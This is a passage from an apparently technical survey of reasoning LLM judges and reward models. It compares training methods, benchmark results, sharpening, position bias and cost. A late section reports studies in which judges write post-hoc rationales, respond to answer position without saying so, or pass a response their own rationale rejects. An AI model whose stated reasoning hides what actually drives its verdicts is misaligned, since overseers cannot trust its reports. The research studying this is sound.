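For the word tasks, a program wrote the training rationales, so they contained no errors. The rationale for whether "apple, courage, cell" is in alphabetical order contains three checks: whether the answer has the same words as the input (yes), whether "apple" and "courage" are in order (yes), and whether "courage" and "cell" are in order (no). The last check fails, so the rationale ends with a rejection. In effect, GenRM-CoT was learning to write a rubric for each query and apply the all-must-pass rule inside its rationale.

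### Judges that write their own criteria

In 2025, four projects extended this approach from mathematics to general requests, which no single method can check. Each trained a judge to set its own criteria for a request and then apply them.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, a judge trained to write a plan and then carry it out. DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), writes principles and then a critique of the responses. The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into two types and treats each differently. The judge in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has more freedom in how it reasons.

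| Judge | What it writes before the verdict | Main training signal |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | A plan, then its execution | Preference for rationales that reach the right verdict over ones that don't |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Principles, a critique, and a score from 1 to 10 for each response | Reward when the best response gets the highest score |
| RM-R1 | A weighted rubric for chat, or its own solution for reasoning tasks, then an evaluation | Imitation of stronger models, then reward for the right verdict |
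| J1 | Free reasoning, with criteria, a comparison and, when helpful, a reference answer | Reward for the right verdict |

On reasoning tasks, a judge often benefits most from writing its own answer. RM-R1 instructs its judge to solve mathematics and coding problems before judging the responses. EvalPlanner has no such rule but often does the same. When a user asks for an angle of a triangle drawn in a circle, its plan works out that the angle is 76° before listing accuracy, completeness and relevance as criteria. Both judges thus create the reference answer that GenRM-CoT learned to supply line by line. However, a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct response.

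For open requests, RM-R1 writes something close to a rubric. When a user asked about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It then preferred a shorter list with explanations to a longer list that included some items it judged atypical. A version trained without examples from stronger models chose the longer list because it was clear and well organized.

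RM-R1 states weights in its rationale, but no formula multiplies them by scores, so it makes its final judgment holistically. Its evaluation was also questionable, since one of the items it called untypical, vision loss, is a known complication of the disease.

The criteria can have the same faults as other model-written tests. For a Python function that separates groups of parentheses, EvalPlanner's plan lists inputs and expected outputs, like a set of code tests. Several of these tests require an error when the parentheses are unbalanced, although the user described the groups as balanced and never asked for error handling. EvalPlanner also can't run the code, so it must predict the output by reading it.

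These judges differ in whether they choose their criteria before or after reading the responses. To make training examples for EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues had a model write each plan from the request alone. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 read the responses first. This could help them find criteria that separate the responses, which Sun and colleagues found lacking in ordinary model-written rubrics. But a judge could also favor one response after reading both and then choose criteria that support it.

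### The reward for a right verdict

GenRM-CoT only imitates rationales. The later judges also learn from whether their own rationales lead to the right verdict. With l as the label and l̂ as the judge's verdict, RM-R1's reward is

R = 1 if l̂ = l, and R = −1 otherwise.

DeepSeek-GRM uses the same values, with 1 only when the labeled best response scores higher than every other, so a tie for first place counts as a failure. J1 gets 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

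Training looks for the judge that maximizes

average R − β × D,

where D measures how far the judge's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the judge closer to its starting behavior. Liu and colleagues used a large β to keep DeepSeek-GRM's output in the right format. Whitehouse and colleagues used 0.01 for the 8B version of J1 and zero for the 70B version.

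All three projects trained their judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several rationales for the same input, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose J1 writes five rationales and two reach the right verdict. The average reward is 0.4, so the two successes are 0.6 above average and the three failures are 0.4 below it. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from that input.

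With a penalty of −1 for failures, the average would be −0.2 and the differences would be 1.2 and 0.8, exactly twice as large as with 0. The standard form of GRPO removes this factor of two by dividing by the spread of the rewards, so the choice between 0 and −1 should hardly matter. Whitehouse and colleagues tried both on the 8B version of J1 and concluded that rewarding only right verdicts worked best. Three of the six test scores moved by 0.3 points or less, but the others changed by +2.9, −2.6 and −6.3. These larger changes are probably mostly chance variation between training runs, so differences of two or three points in similar experiments are weak evidence.

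EvalPlanner learns from the same kind of information by a different method. For each prompt, the model writes five plans and carries out each plan eight times, four times for each order of the two responses. Saha and colleagues pair executions that reached the right verdict with ones that didn't. They then train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes it more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other.

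All of these methods need labeled pairs, but people don't have to supply the labels. EvalPlanner and J1 were trained on about 22,000 synthetic pairs. For general requests, a model altered the request and answered the new version, producing a plausible but worse response to the original. For math problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer.

The reward formula doesn't check the rationale. A judge that guesses is right half the time, and each lucky guess makes its rationale more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding J1 only when it judged a pair correctly with the responses in both orders. Guessing then succeeds only a quarter of the time, and always choosing the first response never succeeds. With the 8B version, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7% on a set of questions with known answers. The share of pairs judged correctly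 in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

### Learning to start

A model that rarely reaches the right verdict learns little from rewards, so DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 both start training with imitation. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues had models write principles and critiques, then kept those that led to the right choice. They dropped inputs that the model judged correctly every time as too easy. For difficult inputs, they sometimes told the model which response was best.

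This hint is less useful than GenRM's reference solution because it points to the verdict without helping the model find the error, so the model can write a justification without finding anything. Liu and colleagues found that models given the hint sometimes took shortcuts in their critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues ran a similar risk when they asked stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain why the labeled response was better, and then trained RM-R1 on about 8,700 of these explanations.

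The imitation stage helped but wasn't essential. Reward-based training raised DeepSeek-GRM's average benchmark score from 66.1 to 68.7 without the filtered critiques, and the final score was 69.9 with them. In tests with a 14B version of RM-R1, training with rewards alone became unstable near the end, while training that began with imitation improved smoothly.

### Does the gain come from reasoning or from criteria?

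A judge that writes criteria in its rationale combines two methods, so a higher score doesn't show which one helped. Experiments that add or change one part at a time give better evidence.

| Judge | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | Imitate whole rationales instead of verdicts alone | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| EvalPlanner | Add preference training on right and wrong rationales | 86.8 | 90.5 |
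| EvalPlanner | Replace free plans with lists of criteria | 86.8 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlanner | Replace free plans with verification questions | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| RM-R1 | Add reward-based training | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| RM-R1 | Add written rubrics or solutions | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| RM-R1 | Add sorting into chat and reasoning | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| RM-R1 | Add imitation of stronger models | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Add written principles | 67.5 | 69.9 |

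The EvalPlanner and RM-R1 scores are from RewardBench, and the DeepSeek-GRM scores are averages over several benchmarks. Training the judge on the outcome of its own reasoning brought the largest gain for both EvalPlanner and RM-R1, 3.7 points each. Learning to write rationales by imitation added only 0.6 points to EvalPlanner's score, and written rubrics or solutions added 0.6 to RM-R1's. The individual gains from sorting and imitation are small enough to be due to chance, although Chen and colleagues call sorting, imitation and reward-based training "all indispensable".

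EvalPlanner did worse when its plans had to be lists of criteria. It scored 83.9, about the same as the untrained model (84.0) and lower than a model trained to give only verdicts (86.2). Free plans can include criteria, but also a worked solution or a set of test inputs. J1 was less sensitive to format. When Whitehouse and colleagues replaced its free reasoning with EvalPlanner's plan and execution, the 8B version did better on three of six tests and worse on the other three.

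DeepSeek-GRM provides the best evidence for written criteria, since removing its principles lowered its score by 2.4 points. But writing principles barely helped a judge that wasn't trained to write them. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. The weaker Gemma 2 27B rose from 59.1% to 64.0% on these pairs, but neither model gained on a set of instruction-following questions.

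Liu and colleagues also tested principles that had already led GPT-4o to the right verdict. These raised GPT-4o to 77.8% and Gemma to 68.0%. Because the principles were selected using the answer key, the result shows how much a judge could gain from better principles, not how well it would do on new pairs. Like the experiments on RubricBench, the result suggests that the quality of the criteria matters more than whether the judge writes any.

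RewardBench is also a poor test of reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes it as "already close to saturation", meaning the best verifiers have little room to improve. The full EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on it, while LMUnit, which writes no rationale, scored 93.4 with weights learned on half of the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with the same 32B model trained only to give the right verdict. The difference depended heavily on the benchmark.

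| Benchmark | Verdict only | RM-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 91.4 | 0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 79.1 | 3.7 |
| RMB | 65.9 | 73.0 | 7.1 |

RM-Bench tests whether a verifier notices subtle errors in content and ignores differences in style, and RMB is another set of comparisons between responses. The larger differences on these two benchmarks suggest that the experiments on RewardBench understate the value of reasoning. But RM-R1 also had reward-based training, which the verdict-only model lacked. In a closer comparison, both models learned by imitation from the same set of about 9,000 examples, one with rationales and one without. The model trained with rationales averaged 79.2 over the three benchmarks, and the other averaged 76.6. Even here, part of the gain could come from what the stronger models put into the rationales.

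J1 and EvalPlanner used the same training data, so comparing them shows how much the training method matters. With 70B models, J1 did better on JudgeBench (60.0% against 56.6%, counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders) and slightly worse on RewardBench (93.3 against 93.8). With 8B models, J1 led by almost 12 points on JudgeBench. J1 generated new rationales throughout training, while EvalPlanner learned from two fixed batches. The new rationales seem to have helped the smaller model more.

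### How much averaging helps

GenRM-CoT averages the probability of one word across samples, but written scores can be combined too. DeepSeek-GRM can score each response from 1 to 10 several times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 samples, the total can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rare. Its average benchmark result rose from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight, but only to 71.0 with 32.

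Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model to predict which sets of principles and critiques were correct. Keeping only the half of the 32 samples that this model rated higher raised the score to 72.8. Writing principles added about as many points with eight samples (2.6) as with one (2.4), so the principles didn't help mainly by adding variety.

Averaging made a much larger difference to the version of J1 that scores one response at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained this version on pairs of responses and rewarded it for scoring the better response higher, so nobody had to supply target scores. On questions with known answers, the 70B model ranked the right response higher in 65.0% of pairs when each response got a single score, and in 74.8% when each got the average of 32 scores.

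Much of that gain came from breaking ties. The single scores tied on 13.7% of the pairs, and each tie counted as a failure. With half credit for ties, the starting figure would be about 71.9%, and averaging would add only 3 points. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced a judge's most likely grade with its expected score. The version of J1 that compares two responses directly has no ties to break. On a wider set that included human preferences, a majority vote over 32 rationales raised its accuracy only from 69.6% to 70.4%.

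### Reasoning judges in 2026

Newer judges are still trained with a reward for correct verdicts. *JURIST* (2026) uses this reward, without any example rationales, to train small judges that compare programs. Their reasoning covers topics such as how a program handles unusual inputs and how its running time grows.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also rewards a judge when its rationale is consistent with human reasoning, which addresses right verdicts reached for wrong reasons. This reward can't replace the one for the verdict, because a judge trained without the verdict reward learned to write reasoning that matched the human reasoning and then gave verdicts that contradicted it.

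By mid-2026, the judges of 2025 no longer ranked near the top. *Skill-RM* (2026) compares several of them with an ordinary reward model and with its own method. That method gives a judge different kinds of evaluation criteria through a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions and resources.

| Verifier | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Reward model, no rationale | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
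| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | Reasoning judge | 73.4 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B, five votes | Judge that writes a rubric | 67.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning judge | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skill-RM, 27B | Judge with a skill | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

All three 8B verifiers start from Qwen3-8B. The one that writes no rationale has the highest average, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a better verifier than a well-trained reward model. But their training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Skill-RM also has an advantage over RM-R1 because its underlying model, Qwen3.5, is much newer. General models have improved even faster. Norman and colleagues measured 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench, far above every score in the table.

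Long rationales can also use up a judge's token limit before it reaches a verdict. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, but 83.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some of its outputs stopped before the verdict. J1 had the same limit, and EvalPlanner had half that. A developer who sees only the lower score could mistake unfinished rationales for bad judgment. Measuring how often a judge finishes within the limit it will have in use helps avoid this mistake.

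## When reasoning makes a judge better and when it makes it worse

GenRM-CoT and J1 became more accurate when they learned to reason before scoring, but reasoning first can also make a judge worse. Wang and colleagues had four judges score responses with and without first writing a brief explanation. The judges graded either one response at a time or two responses together in one prompt. Using the expected score, the judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

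The table gives their accuracy (%) on RewardBench when they graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Most likely grade, explained | Most likely grade, direct | Expected score, explained | Expected score, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

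With the expected score, explaining first cost the three small judges 7 to 11 points and GPT-4o less than 1.

LMUnit showed a similar loss. When the 70B version scored without writing rationales, it averaged 77.1 over RewardBench, FLASK and BiGGen-Bench. When it wrote a rationale before each score, its average fell to 70.0, and it lost at least 5 points on every benchmark. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to fix this by applying direct preference optimization to pairs of good and bad rationales. The best version used rationales from a stronger model and was trained to favor those that led to the right score, but this raised the average only to 71.1. Including rationales in the training data did no harm as long as LMUnit didn't write them when scoring. Its average was then 77.1, compared with 76.9 when the training data had no rationales.

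### Sharpening

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the loss to sharpening, in which a judge's probabilities concentrate on one grade after it writes a rationale. Suppose a judge gives response A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives response B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The expected scores are 7.4 and 6.2, so A wins.

Now suppose the judge reasons first, and 60% of the rationales it might write about each response lead to a 7. Once it has written a rationale, it puts nearly all the probability on the grade that rationale supports. If the judge always follows its most likely line of reasoning, both responses get a 7 and the expected scores tie as well. If it picks a line of reasoning at random, the responses still tie 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

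The measurements fit this account. On the 1-to-9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

Sharpening should reduce accuracy more with the expected score than with the most likely grade, which ignores the rest of the distribution. Averaged over the four judges, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points with the expected score and only 1.4 with the most likely grade. For GPT-4o, the explanation made the most likely grade 1.1 points more accurate, but this didn't make up for the information it removed from the distribution. The small judges did worse with an explanation on both measures, so sharpening probably isn't their only problem, and their explanations may also have led them to wrong grades.

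Wang and colleagues used one prompt for each format and one short explanation for each score, so their results provide little evidence about judges that reason at length or average over several rationales.

### When judges need a rationale

The same study found the opposite effect when small judges chose the better of two responses. When the judges gave no explanation, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained to grade, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 80.0% to 76.5%. GPT-4o's fell 1.4 points on MT-Bench but rose 1.9 on RewardBench.

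Prometheus-2-7B evidently failed at the task, since its score of 33.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. But it could judge these responses without reasoning in another format, scoring 81.6% when it graded each response alone and 80.9% when it graded both in one prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing a grade for each response acts as a small reasoning step before the comparison.

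On three datasets, GPT-4o was 3 to 8 points more accurate at ranking six or seven responses at once when it wrote the ranking directly than when it took the intermediate step of comparing every pair. The answer key for one dataset came from GPT-4o's own choices without explanations, which favors the direct method, but the direct method was also more accurate on the other two.

The strongest evidence for reasoning comes from models trained to reason at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The models chose between the two responses in each RewardBench pair, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy (%) and how much computation it used relative to giving a verdict directly.

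| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Direct, with seven solved examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Direct, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning mode | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

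Reasoning added about 19 points on hard chat pairs and on the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. It added only 1 point on ordinary chat, where the direct verdict was already right 95% of the time. On safety, a rubric helped more than reasoning did. The safety rubrics defined a proper refusal and penalized needless ones, and a judge can't work out such a policy by reasoning about the responses.

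Reasoning couldn't make up for a very weak model. The 0.6-billion-parameter version improved from 51.5% to 70.3% on the reasoning category but stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

This comparison favors reasoning in two ways. The judges had to choose between responses, the format in which Wang's small judges also needed an explanation. Jayarao and colleagues used only the judge's written verdict, so the direct version got no benefit from its token probabilities.

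*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) looked at individual cases and found a similar pattern. Reasoning helped when a judge had to check steps or reconcile several criteria, as in mathematics and code. It made little difference on short factual questions, where judges usually agreed with or without it. It sometimes did harm by introducing considerations irrelevant to the request.

### Bias and consistency

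Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4B model kept its verdict after a change that shouldn't matter. Most of the changes added a sentence to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses.

| Change | Verdict unchanged, direct (%) | Verdict unchanged, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claiming that most people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
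| Naming a supposed author | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Giving the author a demographic identity | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant story about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Lengthening the worse response | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Part of the improvement may come from the higher accuracy. A judge is easy to sway when it can't tell which response is better, and reasoning makes this happen less often. The benefit may not extend to brief explanations, since Wang and colleagues found that these made severe position bias more common.

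Feng and colleagues tested consistency without labels. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make them all fit a single ranking. In the difficult half, one model wrote all six answers, so they are similar in quality.

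Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high improved both measures, but Feng and colleagues call the effect minor. Having the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers helped more. It led to a 16.1% reduction in verdict changes when the answers were swapped and an 11.0% reduction in violations of a single consistent ranking.

They attribute this to what they call situational preference, in which a judge changes its criteria from pair to pair. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they form a circle. Reasoning about each pair separately doesn't prevent this, but using the same rubric for every pair makes it less likely. The rubric could still contain the wrong criteria, and on RubricBench, rubrics that judges wrote themselves raised most judges' accuracy by only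 a few points.

Training a judge to reason had mixed effects on SAGE. JudgeLRM is a family of judges trained with rewards for their reasoning. The 7B version changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped on 64% of the difficult pairs, compared with 82% for the model it started from. The 3B version got worse, going from 69% to 76%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model overfitted to flaws in the training data.

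The effect of reasoning on a judge's sensitivity to answer order also depends on the subject. On difficult mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 28% of pairs, compared with 49% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. On questions about following precise instructions, both changed their verdicts on about 45% of pairs. The two models also differ in other training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap in mathematics.

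### Structured reasoning and reference answers

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study, tested how reasoning affects judges that grade written mathematical solutions, using two sets of competition problems with human grades. Reasoning freely often made the judges less consistent and had no significant effect on their agreement with the human grades, although this task should suit a judge that reasons because the solutions have steps to check. Carefully structured reasoning removed this loss of consistency and often led to better agreement than direct scoring, especially with models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

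A simpler method, in which the judge compared the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass, was more dependable than either. It ranked among the top three methods for all five judges and first for three of them.

These results are compatible with the 19-point gain that Jayarao and colleagues found on mathematics and code. Their judge only had to pick the better of two responses, while a grader of competition mathematics has to decide how many points an incomplete proof deserves. Reasoning can uncover a faulty step, but the judge still wouldn't know how many points the graders would deduct for it. Competition problems may also be too hard for a judge to solve, but a judge with a reference answer doesn't need to solve them.

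*Mixture of Graders* compared 13 grading methods on the same kinds of problems. Comparison with a reference was the best on average, but in hindsight another method was better in 76% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the right method depends on the problem, because if all 13 methods were equally good and differed only by luck, any one of them would fail to come first about 92% of the time. Better evidence is that a small model trained to choose a method based on the problem and the reference answer reduced the squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best single method.

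### Showing the judge the answerer's reasoning

Seeing the answering model's reasoning gives a judge more to check, but it can also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. It got 23.2% right. Judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with and without its reasoning. The percentages below are calculated from the study's error rates.

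| Judge | Correct passed, answer only | Correct passed, with reasoning | Flawed caught, answer only | Flawed caught, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 96 | 50 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 83 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 | 75 | 55 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 | 56 | 71 | 92 |

The weak judge accepted far more answers after seeing the reasoning. Its pass rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0%, and its overall accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both mainly became stricter. Claude rejected almost half of the correct answers after reading their reasoning. Its strictness raised its accuracy only because most of the answers were wrong.

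In one example, the question was about the woman in the video for the Green Day song "21 Guns". The answering model named the wrong album for the song, then gave a plausible story about the wrong woman. Each step followed from the one before, so a judge that didn't know the facts had little basis for rejecting the answer.

On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the same effect looked like an improvement. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it was given the reasoning. But 94% of the answers were correct, and the judge now passed 99% of all answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 60% to 13%, though the set contained only 30 wrong answers.

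When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into some of the reasoning, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and false facts had a stronger effect. The judges were therefore responding partly to how smoothly the reasoning read, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

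### Remedies for sharpening

One remedy is to average the scores from several rationales. In the example with responses A and B, suppose the judge writes five rationales for each response. The averages tie only if all ten rationales lead to a 7, which happens 0.6% of the time, compared with 36% when the judge writes one rationale for each. Averaging recovers information about the score distribution that is lost with a single rationale, but the judge has to generate several times as much text.

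Another remedy is to change the training. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, trained a judge to write a rationale and then give an accurate expected score. For an input x, a rationale v and a correct score y, the loss is

L = λ(ŷ − y)² − log p(v, y | x),

where ŷ is the expected score after the rationale and λ is normally 1. The two terms are the squared-error and next-token losses that LMUnit's training also uses.

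The training has two stages. In the first, the judge learns from rationales written by GPT-4. It then writes its own rationale for every training example. In the second stage, training restarts from the original model and uses these new rationales, paired with the correct scores. The table shows the average correlation with the reference scores on four datasets for Mistral-7B.

| Training loss | Rationales in training | How the score is read | Correlation |
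|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | None | Written score | 0.488 |
| Next-token | GPT-4's | Written score | 0.557 |
| Next-token | The judge's own | Written score | 0.521 |
| Next-token | The judge's own | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Squared error | None | Expected score | 0.623 |
| Both | GPT-4's | Expected score | 0.556 |
| Both (TRACT) | The judge's own | Expected score | 0.650 |

With ordinary training and written scores, GPT-4's rationales raised the correlation by 0.069. With the squared error and expected scores, GPT-4's rationales lowered it by 0.067, while the judge's own rationales raised it by 0.027. The third and fourth rows are for the same trained judge, and using its expected score instead of its written one raised the correlation by almost 0.1. The sharpened distribution therefore still contains some useful information, at least in this judge.

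Chiang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's rationales did harm because the judge learned to score from text it couldn't write itself. After the first stage, its typical error on training examples was 0.12 points when it followed GPT-4's rationale and 0.63 when it followed its own. The second-stage judge trained on the first-stage judge's rationales instead, and its typical error was 0.45 whether it followed one of those or its own.

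LMUnit may have had the same problem, because it also learned from another model's rationales. This would explain why preference training helped so little, since the best version used even more text from a stronger model.

TRACT's advantage over direct scoring is small and uneven. On the dataset most like its training data, reasoning made almost no difference (0.931 against 0.932). The largest gain was on MT-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.555. Averaging over up to five rationales improved the ordinary judges but not TRACT. Even so, TRACT with one rationale did better than a judge with ordinary training on the same data did with several.

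*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) estimates the chance that a verdict is right by using a probe, a simple formula fitted to the judge's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). The probe's estimates are well calibrated for judges that reason, including J1, and don't require sampling more rationales. The probe requires access to the model's internals and TRACT requires access to its token probabilities, so developers can't use either method with many commercial models.

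### Does the rationale determine the verdict?

A judge could settle on a verdict while reading the responses and then write a rationale to justify it. In that case, writing the rationale would use more compute without improving the judgment, and developers who read it would learn little about why the judge chose that verdict.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied this by attaching misleading labels to texts. They asked five small judges to compare two paraphrases of the same summary, one labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarizing program. After the verdict, they swapped the labels and asked again. Only the labels had changed, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

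| Method | Verdicts changed after the swap (%) |
|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 76–85 |
| Verdict based on four stated criteria | 76–82 |
| Notes with quotations first, then scores, then a verdict | 5–22 |

In the third method, the judge couldn't change its notes and had to base its scores on them alone. When it saw no labels, it also declared a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs, which is the right answer for two paraphrases. But ties don't fully explain its stability. The judges that used the four criteria also declared many ties when they saw no labels, yet they changed their verdicts about as often as those that gave only a short explanation.

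The order of the output may explain more, because the prompts for the first two methods list the verdict before the explanation, too late for the explanation to affect the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed substantially even when the verdict didn't. The study tested only judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, covered only summaries, and gave no margins of error.

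When the rationale comes first, it can strongly affect the score. Chiang and colleagues showed this in an experiment where the judge and the input were the same and only the rationale differed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about judges that may answer that the evidence conflicts. It examined the verdict probabilities to see whether a judge had nearly given that answer. The probabilities were uninformative because the judge had already committed to a verdict in its rationale, and the verdict only "transcribes that commitment".

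A judge's rationale can determine its verdict and still leave out what shaped the rationale. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) probed four judges and found that their activations before the verdict predict whether it will change when the responses switch places. A judge whose rationale discusses only accuracy and clarity may therefore be responding to position. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which covered 64 models, a probe often recovered the human preference even when the judge's verdict was wrong. The probe's advantage over the verdict was largest on pairs designed to mislead and mostly disappeared on rubric tasks without misleading surface features. Neither study shows that the judges used the information the probes found.

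A judge can also give a verdict that contradicts its own rationale. In Han and Kim's check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response should fail and then passed it. A more direct test of whether verdicts depend on rationales would insert an error into a judge's own rationale and measure how often the verdict follows the error.

### Conditions that fit the results

On RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, the effect of an explanation on Llama-3.1-8B depended on the form of the verdict. Without one, the judge scored 11.7 points higher when it graded each response alone but 13.7 points lower when it chose between two responses. The judge and the pairs were the same in both cases, so neither the subject of the question nor the size of the judge can explain these results by itself.

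A rationale is most likely to help when the judge has to work something out, such as a calculation or a close comparison, and is capable of doing so. It also matters whether the judge has learned to use its own reasoning. Qwen3's reasoning mode and TRACT both improved on direct scoring, while brief explanations on request and LMUnit's imitated rationales often made scores worse. When the hard part is knowing what standard to apply, as with safety policies or partial credit, a rubric or a reference answer can help more than free reasoning.

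The case for direct scoring is strongest when a judge grades general responses on a scale and developers can read its token probabilities. TRACT provides the fairest comparison for this use, because Chiang and colleagues trained both the reasoning and direct-scoring versions for the task and read the expected score from each. Reasoning raised the correlation by only 0.027. If the judge returns only a written verdict, developers lose the main advantage of direct scoring, and a judge trained to reason is the better choice for mathematics, code and other close comparisons.

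## One better verifier, more samples, or more verifiers

Reasoning and multiple tests both take more computation than a single direct score. Developers could instead use the same computation to generate more responses to choose from, or to have several different verifiers check each response.

### What each design costs

Suppose a prompt and response total 1,000 tokens, a rationale takes 150, and a direct score takes five (LMUnit's score comes at the fifth output token). Suppose also that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. The table gives the cost of judging one response, in units of the cost of reading one token.

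| Design | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Cost if the shared text needs only one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct score | 1,000 | 5 | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| One rationale | 1,000 | 150 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Eight tests, scored directly | 8,000 | 40 | 8,200 | 1,200 |
| 32 rationales | 32,000 | 4,800 | 56,000 | 25,000 |

Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens because the model processes them in parallel. It generates output one token at a time, so a 150-token rationale takes 150 passes.

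Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that LMUnit is cheaper than a judge that writes one rationale, because they estimate that eight LMUnit tests need 6 to 12 times fewer output tokens, though about 8 times as many input tokens. Their estimate implies about two output tokens per test. With five per test, LMUnit would need only 2.5 to 5 times fewer output tokens than the judge. Comparing the input and output ratios is also misleading, because a judge usually reads far more than it writes. In the table, eight tests cost almost five times as much as one rationale if the model rereads the prompt and response for each test. The tests are cheaper only if the system processes the prompt and response once and reuses that work, which it can do when the test comes last.

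### More solutions or more checking

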